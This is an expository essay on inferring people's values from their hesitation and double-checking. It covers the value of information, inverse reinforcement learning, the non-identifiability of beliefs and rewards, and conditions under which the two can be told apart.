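# Hesitation, Hedging and Double-Checking: Telling What People Value from What They Do Not Know

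## Why one hesitation can have several causes

Preference inference means using people's behavior to work out what they want. Economists estimate how much commuters value travel time from the routes they take, shops guess customers' tastes from their purchases, and engineers infer goals from human demonstrations so that a machine can pursue them. Most of this work is based on which option a person picked. An observer can also learn something when people slow down before picking, qualify their answers or go back to check. It is hard to say exactly what, because quite different states of mind produce the same hesitation.

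A driver may slow down as she approaches a crossing for several different reasons, and the driver behind her sees the same brake lights in each case. Fog may keep her from seeing whether the way is clear. She may see a pedestrian whom a parked van hides from the driver behind. Or she may see perfectly well that the road is clear, but slow down because the thought of hurting someone weighs on her far more than on most drivers.

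In *People as Sensors*, Afolabi, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues (2017) used other drivers' speed and braking to detect what a self-driving car cannot see. Five people each drove a simulator for about an hour, past a bus stop from which a pedestrian emerged in half the trials. The researchers used 1,440 of these encounters to estimate how likely each pattern of speed and braking was when a given patch of road was occupied and when it was empty. They then used Bayes' rule to infer from the driver's behaviour whether a pedestrian was hidden there. The resulting maps were better than those from a standard method that ignored the driver.

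Their model has no term for temperament. It describes one average driver, and all five subjects were told to hold a steady speed between 10 and 15 miles an hour. Invented figures show how much temperament could matter. Suppose a pedestrian stands behind the van one time in ten. An ordinary driver brakes 90% of the time when someone is there and 10% of the time when nobody is, so her brake lights raise the chance of a pedestrian from 10% to 50%. A fearful driver brakes 95% of the time when someone is there and 60% of the time when nobody is, so her brake lights raise it only to 15%. An observer therefore needs to know what a driver cares about to infer from her braking what is on the road, and inferring what she cares about requires knowing what she can see of the road. *Multi-Agent Variational Occlusion Inference Using People as Sensors* (2021) points out a further complication, that a single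 driver's behaviour can fit several arrangements of hidden traffic.

### Four causes

Epistemic difficulty is how hard it is for a person to find out which option is best, given what she knows and can perceive. Fog raises it for a driver, for example. Stakes are how much the person loses, by her own values, if she chooses wrongly. Two drivers at the same crossing in the same weather can therefore have very different stakes, if an accident would haunt one for life and the other would put it down to bad luck.

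Near-indifference can also cause hesitation. When two options are worth almost the same to a person, she is slow to choose although little is at risk. Lamport (1984), in *Buridan's Principle*, gave a reason to expect this seemingly irrational delay from any physical decision-maker. His driver stops at an unguarded railroad crossing with a train on the way and must either go or wait. If he arrives early enough he goes, and if he arrives late enough he waits. The car's position when the train comes through should vary smoothly with the time of arrival, so a narrow range of arrival times between early and late leaves the car on the track. A choice between two discrete options, based on an input that varies continuously, cannot always finish within a fixed time.

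Lamport's driver gets into this trouble only when going and waiting would both be acceptable. He starts across, hesitates, and perhaps switches between brake and accelerator several times. Which option he takes hardly matters, while taking neither could kill him. (Whether anyone has really died this way Lamport left as an open question.)

Finally, a person may hesitate because she does not know what she wants. Hermerén, Brinck and colleagues, in *Value uncertainty and value instability in decision-making*, say that someone is uncertain about her values when she cannot decide how they rank, or how much more one matters than another. Their example is a doctor who is considering antibiotics. The drug may help this patient now but harm other patients later by contributing to antibiotic resistance. The doctor may have no doubt about either consequence and still not know how to weigh one against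 the other, in which case learning more microbiology would not help her.

Value uncertainty is easy to confuse with near-indifference, because in both cases the person may say she can't choose. But a near-indifferent person could toss a coin and lose almost nothing, while for the doctor a coin toss might be a serious mistake by standards she has not yet worked out. Hermerén and colleagues also distinguish value uncertainty from value instability, in which a person's ranking is settled at any given moment but changes from one occasion to the next. The two may look alike to an observer who has only a record of inconsistent choices.

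### When a check is worth its cost

Double-checking is the kind of hesitation that is easiest to put into numbers. Suppose there is a probability p that a person has made an error, that the error would cost her L, and that a check costing k in money, time or effort would catch it. If she skips the check, she loses p times L on average. If she checks, she loses k and nothing more. A person who wants to keep her expected loss low therefore checks when

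p × L > k.

A less reliable check, one that catches only a fraction c of errors, is worth making when c × p × L exceeds k.

Lawyers know the same inequality as a test of negligence. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), the Second Circuit, an American federal appeals court, had to decide who should pay for a barge, the Anna C, that broke loose in New York Harbor, struck a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. The attendant who should have been aboard had been gone for 21 hours. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depends on whether the burden of precaution, B, is less than the probability of the accident, P, multiplied by the injury, L. A storm or a crowded harbour raises P, while B includes the burden of keeping the attendant aboard, since the barge "must not be the bargee's prison." The court left the owner to bear a third of the damage from the sinking. Hand was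 stating what people owe one another, so his L is the harm as a court would count it, whereas L in the rule for checking is the harm as the person herself counts it, which nobody else can look up.

Suppose two people each reread an account number before sending a payment. One is sending $1,000 and thinks there is a 1% chance that the number is wrong. The other is sending $100, but he copied the number from bad handwriting and puts the chance at 10%. Each stands to lose $10 on average, so each should be willing to spend up to $10 worth of time on a check. An observer who sees one of them reread the number cannot tell whether he is doing it because the payment is large or because he doubts the number.

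An observer learns even less from a single check. If the person pays $6 for it, he learns only that p times L is at least $6. If she declines it at $12, he learns that p times L is no more than $12. Seeing her choices at enough prices, he could work out that it is $10, but a 50% chance of losing $20 would still fit everything he had seen, and so would a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $10,000. Decision theorists have proved a more general version of this limit.

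The checking rule is a special case of the value of information, which is the most a person would pay to learn something before she decides. It equals the expected value of making her best choice after learning the answer, minus the expected value of her best choice without it. If no possible answer would change her choice, the information is worth nothing to her, even if she is curious.

Doctors reason this way about tests. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* sets out a model, first described by Pauker and Kassirer in 1975, based on the probability of disease at which a clinician is indifferent between treating and not treating. If treating a sick patient does nine units of good and treating a healthy one does one unit of harm, that probability is 10%, since a tenth of nine equals nine-tenths of one. A perfect test at that point is worth 0.9 units, because the doctor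 can then help the sick patient without harming the healthy one. The threshold also depends on how a particular clinician or patient weighs the risks and benefits, so two doctors who agree on the odds of disease may disagree about whether the test is worth ordering.

This example shows that options can tie in two ways. The doctor's options have equal expected value, but one is much better than the other depending on facts she doesn't yet know, so she should go to considerable lengths to learn them. Someone choosing between two flavours of ice cream that he likes equally also faces options of equal value, but no further information would help him choose. Only his choice is near-indifference as defined above, since the doctor's combines epistemic difficulty with high stakes.

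Value uncertainty fits easily into the inequality, which makes it hard to detect from checking alone. A person might think a certain error is equally likely to bother her as much as losing $2,000 or not at all. If she simply averages the two possibilities, she will check exactly as often as someone who is sure the error would bother her as much as losing $1,000, so her checking won't reveal her doubt. Her doubt might show in something else she does, such as delaying the decision so she can think.

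People sometimes put off decisions even when there is nothing left to find out. In *Weighing waiting* (Duncan, Wengrovitz and colleagues, 2007), 160 students imagined finding a half-price CD player when they might owe $90 for an unexpected repair. Some read that they would learn the next day whether they owed the money, and others read that they definitely did. The shop would hold the player overnight for a nonrefundable fee. When the fee was $5, 35% of the students who didn't yet know about the bill and 43% of those who did chose to wait, which is not a reliable difference. When the fee was $25, only 3% of the first group waited, compared with 27% of the second. A companion experiment about signing up for a course had a similar result. When one seat was left, none of the students who were missing a fact put off the choice, but 21% of those who had all the facts did.

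The value of learning the repair bill cannot explain why someone who already knows the answer would pay $25 to wait until tomorrow. Duncan and colleagues attribute the delay to low confidence in one's own preference. That seems right but incomplete, because low confidence could mean that the student found the options nearly equal or that she did not know how much she wanted the CD player, and the experiment did not separate these. The choices were also imaginary, and each group had 40 students. Still, the experiment is good evidence against the assumption that a person who delays must be missing a fact.

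### Inferring goals and beliefs from behaviour

In machine learning, a person's situation at each moment is called a state, and the things she can do there are her actions. A reward function describes what she is trying to achieve by assigning a number to each state, or to each state and action. A driver's reward function might add points for arriving on time and subtract them for hitting somebody. Her subjective beliefs are the probabilities she acts on, such as the chance that a pedestrian will step out if she keeps her speed, and they may differ from the true probabilities. Her policy is her pattern of behaviour, given as the probability of each action in each state. The observer can hope to see her policy, but not her reward function or beliefs, which are in her head.

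Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring a reward function from observed sequences of actions, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of it. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace IRL to a 2000 paper by Ng and Russell and show how closely IRL matches methods that economists had developed separately. The largest published application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

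To get from behaviour to reward, the observer must assume something about how people turn their goals into actions. Nobody picks the best option every time. A common assumption is Boltzmann rationality, in which better options are exponentially more likely:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value of the action).

Here β (beta) is a number for how reliably the person picks the better option.

Watching the driver at the crossing for another ten years, in the same fog, may not settle what she wants. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would fix it uniquely, and partially identifiable if the data would only narrow it to a set. Rawat and Rust conclude that, without further restrictions, one cannot work back from a policy to the single combination of preferences and beliefs that produced it. Even the reward alone cannot be identified, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part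 II* (2026) stresses that this is a property of the model, which no estimator or amount of data will change. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) explains that an observer who assumes a particular account of how people choose is still left with a set of rewards that fit. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the point from an agent's rewards to its world model, meaning its picture of how its surroundings work.

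### Why the confusion matters

Suppose a commuter takes the long way to work because she wrongly believes the bridge is still closed. Software that assumes she knows the bridge is open will infer that she prefers the long way and keep recommending it. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel, explains that when a model omits something relevant to a choice, the reward it learns can reflect the traveller's beliefs and constraints as well as her preferences. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) built algorithms that allow for false beliefs and inconsistency over time when inferring what someone values. The people in their experiments made similar allowances when they explained another person's choices.

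The opposite mistake is to read caution as ignorance. Suppose a nurse counts out a child's dose and then counts it again, although she knows that the chance of an error is only one in a thousand. If the recount costs $5 worth of her time, it makes sense only if she values the harm of a wrong dose at more than $5,000. An assistant that values the harm at $1,000 will calculate an expected loss of $1, conclude that she is overestimating the risk, and show her the error statistics or drop the second count from the routine. But she already knew the risk, and the assistant went wrong by using its own value for the harm, L, instead of hers.

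Either mistake can go unnoticed while conditions stay the same. Rawat and Rust warn that a model with a wrong assumption about rewards can fit observed behaviour perfectly and still mispredict what people do when their circumstances change. A model in which the driver slows at the crossing because of fog and one in which she slows because of fear could make the same predictions for every foggy morning in the data. On the first clear morning, the first model predicts that she will drive straight through and the second that she will brake.

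## Proofs that choices alone do not fix beliefs and values

A person's checks reveal at most the chance of an error multiplied by how bad the error would be for her. Watching her make many other choices would not by itself separate the two, because even a complete record of how she would choose among all possible bets is compatible with almost any beliefs, provided the observer can adjust the values he attributes to her to match. The ambiguity grows when he watches sequences of actions, and grows further when he allows that she may plan badly.

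### When the value of money depends on what happens

Decision theorists describe a risky choice by listing the ways the world might turn out, which they call states. (In IRL, a state is instead the person's situation at a given moment.) An act such as buying insurance gives the person an outcome in each state. If she maximises expected utility, she multiplies the value of each outcome by the probability of its state, adds up the results and picks the act with the highest total.

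A person's utility is state-dependent if the same outcome is worth more to her in one state than in another. Wakker and Zank (1999) use the example of health insurance in *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space*. A thousand dollars may matter more to someone who has fallen ill and has bills to pay, or less if she is too sick to enjoy spending it.

Suppose Ann thinks she has a 10% chance of falling ill this year. A payoff is worth u1 to her if she is ill and u2 if she is healthy. Beth thinks the chance of illness is 50%, but compared with Ann she values every payoff only a fifth as much in illness and 1.8 times as much in health. The two women put the same value on every act:

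0.1 × u1 + 0.9 × u2 = 0.5 × (0.2 × u1) + 0.5 × (1.8 × u2).

Suppose an insurance policy leaves its owner $900 better off if she falls ill and $100 worse off if she doesn't. Ann thinks her risk of illness is 10% and counts every dollar as one unit of utility, so she values the policy at 0.1 × 900 − 0.9 × 100 = 0. Beth thinks her risk is 50% and counts the gain and the loss as 180 units each, so she values it at 0.5 × 180 − 0.5 × 180 = 0. If the premium falls by a dollar, they both buy, and if it rises by a dollar, they both decline. A doctor who knew that the true risk was 10% would want to reassure Beth, who overestimates it fivefold, but he could not tell which woman was in his office by offering her insurance or any other bet on her health.

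The same construction works for any beliefs. If a person gives a state probability p, the observer can replace p with any other positive probability q and multiply her utilities in that state by p/q, as long as the new probabilities add up to one. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) gives the proof for any finite number of states.

The axioms that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954 do not rule this out. He showed that a person whose preferences satisfy them acts as if she had exactly one set of probabilities, but those probabilities are unique only if the observer also assumes that utility does not depend on the state, which the axioms do not imply. Two of the axioms, P3 and P4, appear to exclude state-dependent utility. Under P3, someone who prefers one outcome to another must prefer it whatever state occurs, so she can't want an umbrella in the rain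 and hate having one in the sun. Under P4, the event she would rather bet on must not change with the size of the prize. But both axioms restrict only preferences, and Ann and Beth have identical preferences, so if Ann satisfies the axioms, Beth does too.

It isn't even obvious what the assumption means. Baccelli discusses an exchange-rate example from Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1990). Suppose a man is indifferent between winning $200 if some event happens and winning $200 if it doesn't. If dollars are worth the same to him either way, he must think the event has a 50% chance. Now suppose a euro buys one dollar if the event happens and two dollars if it doesn't. The man will be indifferent between €200 if it happens and €100 if it doesn't. An observer who assumes that euros are worth the same to him either way, and that he values each euro equally, will conclude that he gives the event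 a one in three chance.

According to *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, the claim that Savage's probabilities are a person's real beliefs is therefore untestable. That is correct if choices are the only evidence, but the problem matters more in some cases than in others. When people bet small sums on the weather in a distant city, a dollar is presumably worth about the same to them in rain and in sunshine, so their bets are a fair guide to what they believe. The assumption that money is worth about the same whatever happens is least plausible for illness, accidents and harm to other people, which people tend to be careful about.

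In 1961 the economist Jacques Drèze found a way to separate beliefs from values when the person can influence what happens. Suppose Ann takes less care of herself when she is insured, so that her chance of falling ill is 10% without insurance and 20% with it. To describe her as having Beth's beliefs and values, an observer multiplies Ann's utilities by 0.2 in illness and 1.8 in health and divides her probabilities by the same numbers. This gives 0.5 and 0.5 when Ann is uninsured, but 1 and 0.44 when she is insured, which can't be probabilities because they add up to more than one. Baccelli proves that every such rescaling fails if the person has enough influence, meaning that her acts lead to at least as many linearly independent sets of probabilities as there are states.

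His proof assumes that exerting the influence takes her no effort, or the same effort whatever she does, and that the multipliers are the same for every act. Unlike Drèze, he thinks influence is unnecessary. Someone who judges each act by the least favourable of several probability estimates uses different probabilities for different acts, so her choices can also reveal her beliefs. The problem remains unsolved for an ordinary expected-utility maximiser with no influence over events.

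Another approach is to ask hypothetical questions. Schmeidler and colleagues (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, add to a person's actual preferences the ones she would have if the states had stipulated probabilities. If Ann is told to suppose that her chance of illness is 50%, the observer knows the belief behind her answers and can work out her utilities from them. He can then use those utilities to infer her real belief from her real choices. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) generalises the method, using a second set of preferences over lotteries whose prizes are combinations of a state and an outcome. Nobody can give Ann a ticket for "illness plus $900", so the observer has to rely on what she says she would choose.

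### More unknowns than observations

An observer who watches a sequence of actions has to work out more about the person, because each action affects what she faces next. Suppose she can be in 10 situations and take 3 actions in each. However long he watches, all he can learn about her policy is how often she takes each action in each situation. That makes 20 independent numbers, two for each situation, because the three probabilities in a situation add up to one.

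Rawat and Rust count what he would need to know. With |S| states and |A| actions, the person's rewards, beliefs and patience amount to

1 + |S|(|A| − 1) + |S|²|A|

unknowns, against |S|(|A| − 1) observed choice probabilities. In the example that is 321 against 20. The 1 is her discount factor, which measures how much she cares about later rewards compared with immediate ones. Another 20 are rewards, and 300 are her beliefs about where each action will lead. (The count is approximate. Only 270 of the beliefs are independent, because each set of ten must add up to one, while the 20 rewards already leave out one action in each state, as if its reward were known.)

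Economists usually get rid of the 300 beliefs by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the actual frequencies. That may be reasonable for a commuter who has driven the same road for years, but it can't show whether someone hesitates because she has misjudged the odds, since it rules out misjudgment. An observer can also take the rewards as given and solve for beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite work on professional tennis players that assumes a server wants to win the game and infers his beliefs about his chances from where he serves.

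### Different rewards, same behaviour

Even if an observer knows exactly what a person believes, he can't recover her rewards from her choices alone. How often she chooses each action shows only how much more she values one action than another, relative to the noise in her choices. An action's value combines its immediate reward with the value of everything she expects to follow, so the observer can shift reward between the two in his model and still predict the same behaviour.

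Ng, Harada and Russell described the general recipe in 1999 and called it potential-based reward shaping. Pick any function h that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. Then replace the reward r with

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected h of the next state) − h(s),

where s is the current state, a is the action and γ (gamma) is the discount factor. Whatever the person does, she collects the potential of each state as she enters it and pays it back as she leaves. The terms cancel along the way, and every course of action from the same starting point changes in value by the same amount, so she has no reason to choose differently.

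Consider again the nurse with her $5 recount of a child's dose and her one-in-a-thousand chance of an error. Suppose a wrong dose would be as bad for her as losing $10,000. Let h be −10,000 once a wrong dose has been given and zero otherwise, and ignore discounting because the time is so short. Shaping then moves all the badness of a wrong dose onto skipping the second count, so a nurse with the shaped values hates skipping the count but does not mind a wrong dose.

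| In dollars | Nurse who fears harm | Nurse who hates skipping steps |
|---|---|---|
| Counting again | −5 | −5 |
| Skipping the second count, in itself | 0 | −10 |
| A wrong dose, in itself | −10,000 | 0 |
| Expected value of skipping, if errors are 1 in 1,000 | −10 | −10 |
| Expected value of skipping, if errors are 1 in 10,000 | −1 | −10 |

While errors are one in a thousand, both nurses count again, because counting again scores −5 and not doing so scores −10. If the hospital installs a scanner that makes errors ten times rarer, the nurse who fears harm stops counting twice, but the one who hates skipping steps carries on. The two accounts are equivalent only while each action's outcomes stay as likely as before, since the observer used the old error rate to calculate how much badness to move between the harm and the skipped step. Watching the nurse before and after the change would show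 which account is right, but the observer may need to predict what she will do before anyone installs the scanner.

Rawat and Rust point out that one reward function always fits. If the observer sets the reward for each action equal to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it, he reproduces her behaviour perfectly, but he has only restated what she does.

Economists usually deal with this by assuming that the reward for one action is known in every state. The data then determine the other rewards, given the person's beliefs and discount factor. This does not help much with the nurse, because it requires the observer to assume how much a wrong dose matters to her, which is what he wanted to find out. She has no choices left once she has given the dose, right or wrong, so he must supply the value of each outcome himself. He must also assume how unpleasant she finds either counting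 or not counting, and he can then work out the other from the data.

### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

So far we have assumed that the person is good at getting what she wants, with at most a little random error. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They model a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all her biases and blunders. The observer already knows what she will do in every possible situation, so more observation can't help him. His task is to infer the reward function and the planner from this behaviour.

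Their first theorem is that any reward function fits any behaviour. The proof takes a line. Whatever the reward function, there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed behaviour regardless. Three such splits for the nurse would be:

- She wants nothing. Her planner pays no attention to rewards and has her count twice like a reflex.
- She is a perfect planner, and what she wants is to do exactly what she does. Her reward is 1 for every action she actually takes and 0 for any other, so even her mistakes are what she wanted.
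- She is perfectly anti-rational. She hates everything she does, and picks the worst available action every time.

A helper who knows nothing about the planner cannot rule out a large loss. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Everitt and colleagues (2017), which shows that whatever policy the helper follows, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

Preferring simpler accounts of the nurse does not rule out the silly ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. For any split that fits, running the planner on the reward generates her behaviour, so the split can't be much simpler than the behaviour. Each of the three silly splits consists of the behaviour plus a few lines of code, so all three are among the simplest that fit.

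They also show that a preference for simplicity isn't enough to distinguish a reward from its opposite. In the sensible account, the nurse wants children to be safe and usually manages it. If we reverse the reward, and also reverse the planner so that it pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives, we get a nurse who wants to harm children and fails almost every time. Both accounts make the same predictions, and their programs differ in length by only a few symbols.

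### How strong is the argument?

These results are proved, but program length depends on the programming language. One reviewer of the version submitted to the NIPS machine-learning conference objected that nothing limited the size of a constant in the theorems, and that if it were large, "among the simplest" could cover an enormous number of splits (NIPS published reviews, 2018). The reviewer still expected the central claim to hold, and raised the paper's score after reading a reply. The published version assumes a language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short to write. This assumption seems fair, since it is true of any language people use.

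The last step, that the sensible split is more complex than the silly ones, is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible account must include a lot of detail about human bias that behaviour alone does not determine. For example, people will pay more for a product after looking at a high but irrelevant number, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, so a sensible account has to specify how much of each payment was a mistake.

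This argument is less convincing than the proofs. An account can contain more information than the behaviour it explains and still be the shortest way to generate that behaviour. For example, a program that prints the first billion digits of pi is far shorter than the digits, yet it contains a formula that doesn't appear in them. If people's brains contain something like goals and a procedure for pursuing them, the shortest program for their behaviour might contain them too. Simplicity would then favour the sensible account, but nobody knows whether it does.

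A physicist could also explain the history of the universe with a "law" that lists everything that happens, yet physicists get by with simplicity, so one might object that the argument proves too much. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post by one of the paper's authors, answers that the choice between two physical theories makes no practical difference when they make the same predictions, but the choice between two accounts of someone's preferences can matter a great deal. Two accounts of the nurse may agree about everything she will ever do, while a helper who believes one of them will protect her patients and a helper who believes the other will poison them.

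The reversed nurse is the hardest case to rule out, because it remains a problem even if the conjecture is false. Simplicity can favour one sign over the other by a few symbols at most, and which sign it favours depends on whether "maximise benefits" or "minimise costs" is shorter to write in the language used.

Yet people find out what others want all the time, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that come from neither observation nor a preference for simplicity. They call these assumptions normative because they include views about what counts as rational. One example would be that people get what they want more often than they would by chance, which is enough to rule out the idea that the nurse wants to harm children and keeps failing. But this assumption does not show how much of her double-checking is fear of harm and how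 much is habit, or whether someone else who checks twice has overestimated the risk.

Psychology can supply stronger assumptions. An experimenter who pays people for correct answers has a good idea of what they want, and can measure how far they fall short when they are tired, rushed or distracted. Those measurements can then be used where people's wants are unknown, if we assume that their minds work in much the same way there. That is plausible for memory limits, but less so for anything that depends on how much people care. Armstrong and Mindermann add that judgements of what is rational differ between cultures, and that one person's judgement can change after hearing an argument. So a psychologist can't simply look up which parts of someone's behaviour are errors.

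Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to seduce him by letting him win big, and have concluded from his confidence that she is probably behind. These explanations give her opposite goals and opposite beliefs about who is ahead, but both lead her to call. Evidence other than behaviour might also help to tell them apart.

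If Alice were a computer program, a programmer could read the code to see whether it estimates her chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it calls when the estimate is high or when it is low. The programmer would have to trust that a variable labelled as the probability of winning represents that probability. Doing the same for a human Alice would be harder, because the programmer would have to work out what the activity in her brain represents.

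He could also just ask her, if he assumes that people usually try to tell the truth about small things. Strictly, he needs that assumption because speaking is behaviour too, and a perverse enough planner could have her say the opposite of what she wants. But it is much weaker than assuming that people are rational, and easier to check against other evidence. He can rely on such assumptions under the theorem, which shows only that he can't derive them from what he has seen her do.

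### What behaviour still narrows down

An observer can sometimes make a firm prediction even when several explanations remain possible. Suppose the hospital, instead of buying a scanner, moves the scales to another floor, so that each second count costs an extra $7 worth of time. Counting again is now worth −12 and skipping is worth −10, so both nurses in the table stop counting again. Rawat and Rust cite work from 2021 and 2026 showing that some predictions about new circumstances are the same for every reward function that fits, so they are safe even though the reward function cannot be identified.

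When the explanations disagree, we can still limit the damage. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) call the rewards that fit the evidence the feasible set. They write that most existing methods pick one of these rewards more or less arbitrarily and treat it as the truth. They propose choosing whatever has the smallest worst-case loss across the whole set.

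In the nurse's case, the feasible set includes both columns of the table and every mixture of them. A manager who has just installed the scanner must decide whether to keep the second count. If he keeps it and she only feared harm, he wastes $4, because counting comes to −5 and skipping would have come to −1. If he drops it and she hates skipping steps, she loses $5. The cautious choice is to keep it, since the worst possible loss is then $4. Lazzati and Metelli call this remaining worst-case loss the uninformativeness of the evidence for the decision. The manager should pay no more than that to find out more, for instance by asking her.

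The method needs a feasible set already narrowed by substantial assumptions about how the person plans. Without any such assumptions, the set contains every reward function, and by Everitt and colleagues' result, even the most cautious choice can lose half of the maximum.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* covers a case in which the observer knows an agent's goal but not its beliefs. Its example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B, and tries to get as many good outcomes as possible. The AI has learned exactly what each treatment does in its usual patients, a condition the paper calls grounding. Someone now wants to use it for patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a level found in only 40% of the usual patients.

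Two pictures of how the treatments work give the same results for the usual patients but different results for the new ones. In one, the new patients do well 80% of the time on B and 20% on A. In the other, they do well 40% of the time on B and 80% on A. An observer who has only watched the AI treat its usual patients can't tell which picture it has learned, so can't predict which treatment it will choose for the new patients.

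The observer has still learned something. Before watching, he knew only that the AI might rate B anywhere from 100 percentage points worse than A to 100 points better. Now he knows the range is from 40 points worse to 80 points better. He can rule out a treatment only if another beats it even under the least favourable assumptions about the patients whose blood pressure the drug would change. That is easier when there are few such patients. Suppose 90% of the usual patients already had the new blood pressure, and those among them who did well made up 80% of all patients on B but only 30% of all patients on A. Then B would succeed at least 80% of the time in the new group and A at most 40%, so the observer could be sure that the AI would not choose A.

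No amount of this kind of observation would reveal whether the AI believes its treatments harm anyone. Harm depends on how what happened to a patient compares with what would have happened otherwise. The paper proves that an agent's beliefs about harm or fairness can't be inferred from its behaviour alone.

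## Conditions under which beliefs and values can be told apart

The impossibility proofs no longer apply if an observer assumes more about the person or collects richer data than a record of her acting in one unchanging setting. Since 2019 researchers have worked out what he could infer from several such assumptions and kinds of data. In most cases the extra assumption is that the person's beliefs are correct, so an observer who suspects she is mistaken has reason to check the conditions closely.

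### Decisions made in doubt

An emergency-room doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack can make two kinds of mistake. She can treat someone who isn't having one (a false alarm) or fail to treat someone who is (a missed case). *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) uses this example to illustrate inverse decision theory, which infers from a person's yes-or-no decisions how bad they consider one mistake compared with the other. The theory expresses this comparison as a single number, c, which is the weight the person gives a false alarm when the weights of the two mistakes add up to 1.

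Like the doctors deciding whether to treat meningitis, she has a threshold probability above which she should treat. If q is the probability that the patient is having a heart attack, treating him is the better choice when (1 − q) × c is no more than q × (1 − c), which simplifies to

q ≥ c.

The observer can work backwards from this threshold. If she treats everyone whose risk is 42% or more and nobody whose risk is 38% or less, c must be about 0.4. To estimate c to within ε, with a probability of at most δ of missing by more, he needs at most

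log(2/δ) / (p_c × ε)

decisions, where p_c measures how common patients near the threshold are. If risks are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, p_c is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If patients near the threshold are a tenth as common, he needs 738. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can do better than this in general, except by a constant factor.

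We can't learn anything about c from clear-cut cases. If a perfect test settled every diagnosis, q would always be 0 or 1, and the doctor would treat only the sick whether c was 0.01 or 0.99. Laidlaw and Russell make the same point about quarantine. A decision about a traveller with symptoms and no test result shows how someone weighs freedom against public health, but a decision about a traveller with a negative result from a perfectly accurate test doesn't, because nobody would lock that traveller up.

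An observer who knows what a doctor believes can learn the most about her values from patients for whom she expects treating and not treating to turn out almost equally well on average. A perfect test would be worth the most to her for these patients, so she also has the best reason to hesitate over them.

Laidlaw and Russell consider a doctor in a hurry who looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, but makes the best decisions she can from those. An observer who knows which readings she uses can replace q with the probability of a heart attack given those readings alone, and he needs about as many decisions as before. If he doesn't know, he has to work that out too. The number of decisions he needs then grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, so halving the margin of error takes four times as many. He also needs a technical condition that rules out coincidences in which a rule based on other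 readings happens to match hers.

The observer must specify how her decisions fall short of the best possible. If he assumes only that they are close to it, even unlimited data will not determine c.

### The doctor who doubles every risk

In both models the doctor may overlook evidence, but she and the observer both know how often patients with the readings she does use are having heart attacks. Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge that such frequencies are rarely known in practice and suggest estimating them from data. That would give the observer the true risks, but the doctor acts on what she believes the risks to be.

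Suppose her c is 0.4, so that she considers a missed case 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. Suppose also that she believes every risk is twice its true value, up to a maximum of 100%. She then treats patients whose true risk is at least 20%, because she thinks it is at least 40%. An observer who uses the true risks sees her start treating at 20%. He wrongly concludes that c is 0.2, and that she considers a missed case 0.8/0.2 = 4 times as bad as a false alarm. Observing more patients will only make him more confident in this conclusion.

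The observer cannot detect her mistake from her decisions, because she treats exactly the patients whom an accurate doctor with a c of 0.2 would treat. A doctor who ignores the electrocardiogram is easier to detect, since she will treat two patients alike when their true risks are far apart. In general, the observer can detect mistakes that change how the doctor ranks her patients by risk. Doubling does not change the ranking, except among the patients she is now certain about.

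The same problem affects a fairness test that Laidlaw and Russell propose. They suggest estimating c separately for, say, patients with and without insurance, to see whether a doctor applies the same standard to both. If she overestimates the risks of insured patients only, she will seem to care more about saving their lives. The test would correctly show that she treats the two groups at different levels of true risk, but either her beliefs or her values could be the reason.

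The observer could ask the doctor to write down her estimate of each patient's risk before she decides. If she writes 40% when the true risk is 20%, he can use her number and recover a c of 0.4. This relies on her reporting her estimate honestly.

### Changing the setting

The two nurses in the last section, one who fears harm and one who hates skipping steps, behaved identically until a scanner made errors rarer. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove a general result of this kind. If the person from the earlier example, with 10 states and 3 actions in each, follows the Boltzmann model, her choices in one setting provide 20 of the 30 numbers needed to determine her rewards. The observer can choose the other 10 freely. They correspond to how good she considers it to be in each state, counting everything that might follow.

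If he watches her in a second setting with the same rewards, he has 10 more such values to find, for a total of 20. He also has 30 equations, because the same reward for each action in each state must explain her choices in both settings. If the settings differ enough, these equations determine the rewards up to a constant, which doesn't affect any choice. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the condition in terms of potential-based shaping. The rewards cannot be identified if one potential in the first setting and another in the second can turn the original reward into the same new reward.

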